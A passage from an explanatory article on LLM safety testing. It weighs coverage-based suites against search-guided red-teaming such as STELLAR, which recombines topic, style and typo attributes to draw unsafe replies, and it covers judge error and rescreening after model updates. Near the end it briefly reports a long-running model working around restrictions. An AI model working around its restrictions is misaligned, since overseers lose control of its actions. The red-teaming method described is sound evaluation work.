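Suppose instead that the tester runs each of the 96 three-way tests with ten different requests. If tools are on in half of the 960 replies, she has enough replies to detect a rise from 5% to 10% when tools are switched on. She would need more than three times as many to detect a 5-point interaction, and each combination still has only ten replies. The suite also gives rare combinations too much weight, so to estimate how often real users get harmful answers, she has to weight the results by how often each combination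 occurs in traffic.

When the only aim is to find failures, a search guided by earlier results works better than a suite designed for coverage. STELLAR generates test prompts from combinations of topic, style and typing errors, then keeps recombining the ones that drew the least safe replies. Sorokin and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5-chat, and compared STELLAR with random selection, a suite with four-way coverage, and *ASTRAL* (2025), an earlier method that covers combinations of topic, writing style and persuasion technique. On average, the share of tests that found a failure was 2.2 times as high for STELLAR as for the best alternative. The four-way suite did about as well as random selection.

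That result is evidence against relying on coverage, but it isn't conclusive for deployment attributes. Some of the models failed so often that almost any method would find failures. Sorokin and colleagues also didn't vary the language, the number of turns or the scaffold. STELLAR used the same LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, to guide the search and to label failures, so some of the failures it found may be the judge's mistakes rather than the models'.

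Search results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use either. About 27% of STELLAR's tests on GPT-5-chat ended in failure, but the search concentrates on what has already caused failures, so the rate for ordinary users would be different. A tester can use search to find dangerous combinations, then estimate their failure rates with requests that weren't used in the search.

### When a new model needs a new screen

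A new model version can change which attributes matter. DrugAgent, for example, made GPT-5.2 fail far more often on direct requests but had no such effect on GPT-6-Luna. *TCARD* (2026), which screens the components of a prompt in 21 runs, also notes that the effect of a prompting technique depends on the task and the model.

Rerunning the old suite is useful for checking whether known failures have gone away, but it can't reveal that an attribute now matters if the tester dropped it after screening the previous model and has held it fixed since. Another screen that includes the dropped attributes is therefore needed for a new model, after new safety training for an existing one, or after a major change to the scaffold, which changes what the model reads and can do.

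Smaller changes need less testing. If a company adds a language, it can test that language against the attributes already in the input model. If it rewrites the system prompt to change the assistant's personality, it should first retest persona together with stated purpose and number of turns, then screen again if the results differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain. New abilities can also require new levels of an attribute. If a model keeps working around restrictions where earlier models stopped, as OpenAI's long-running model did, the tests need to add a level with longer agent runs.
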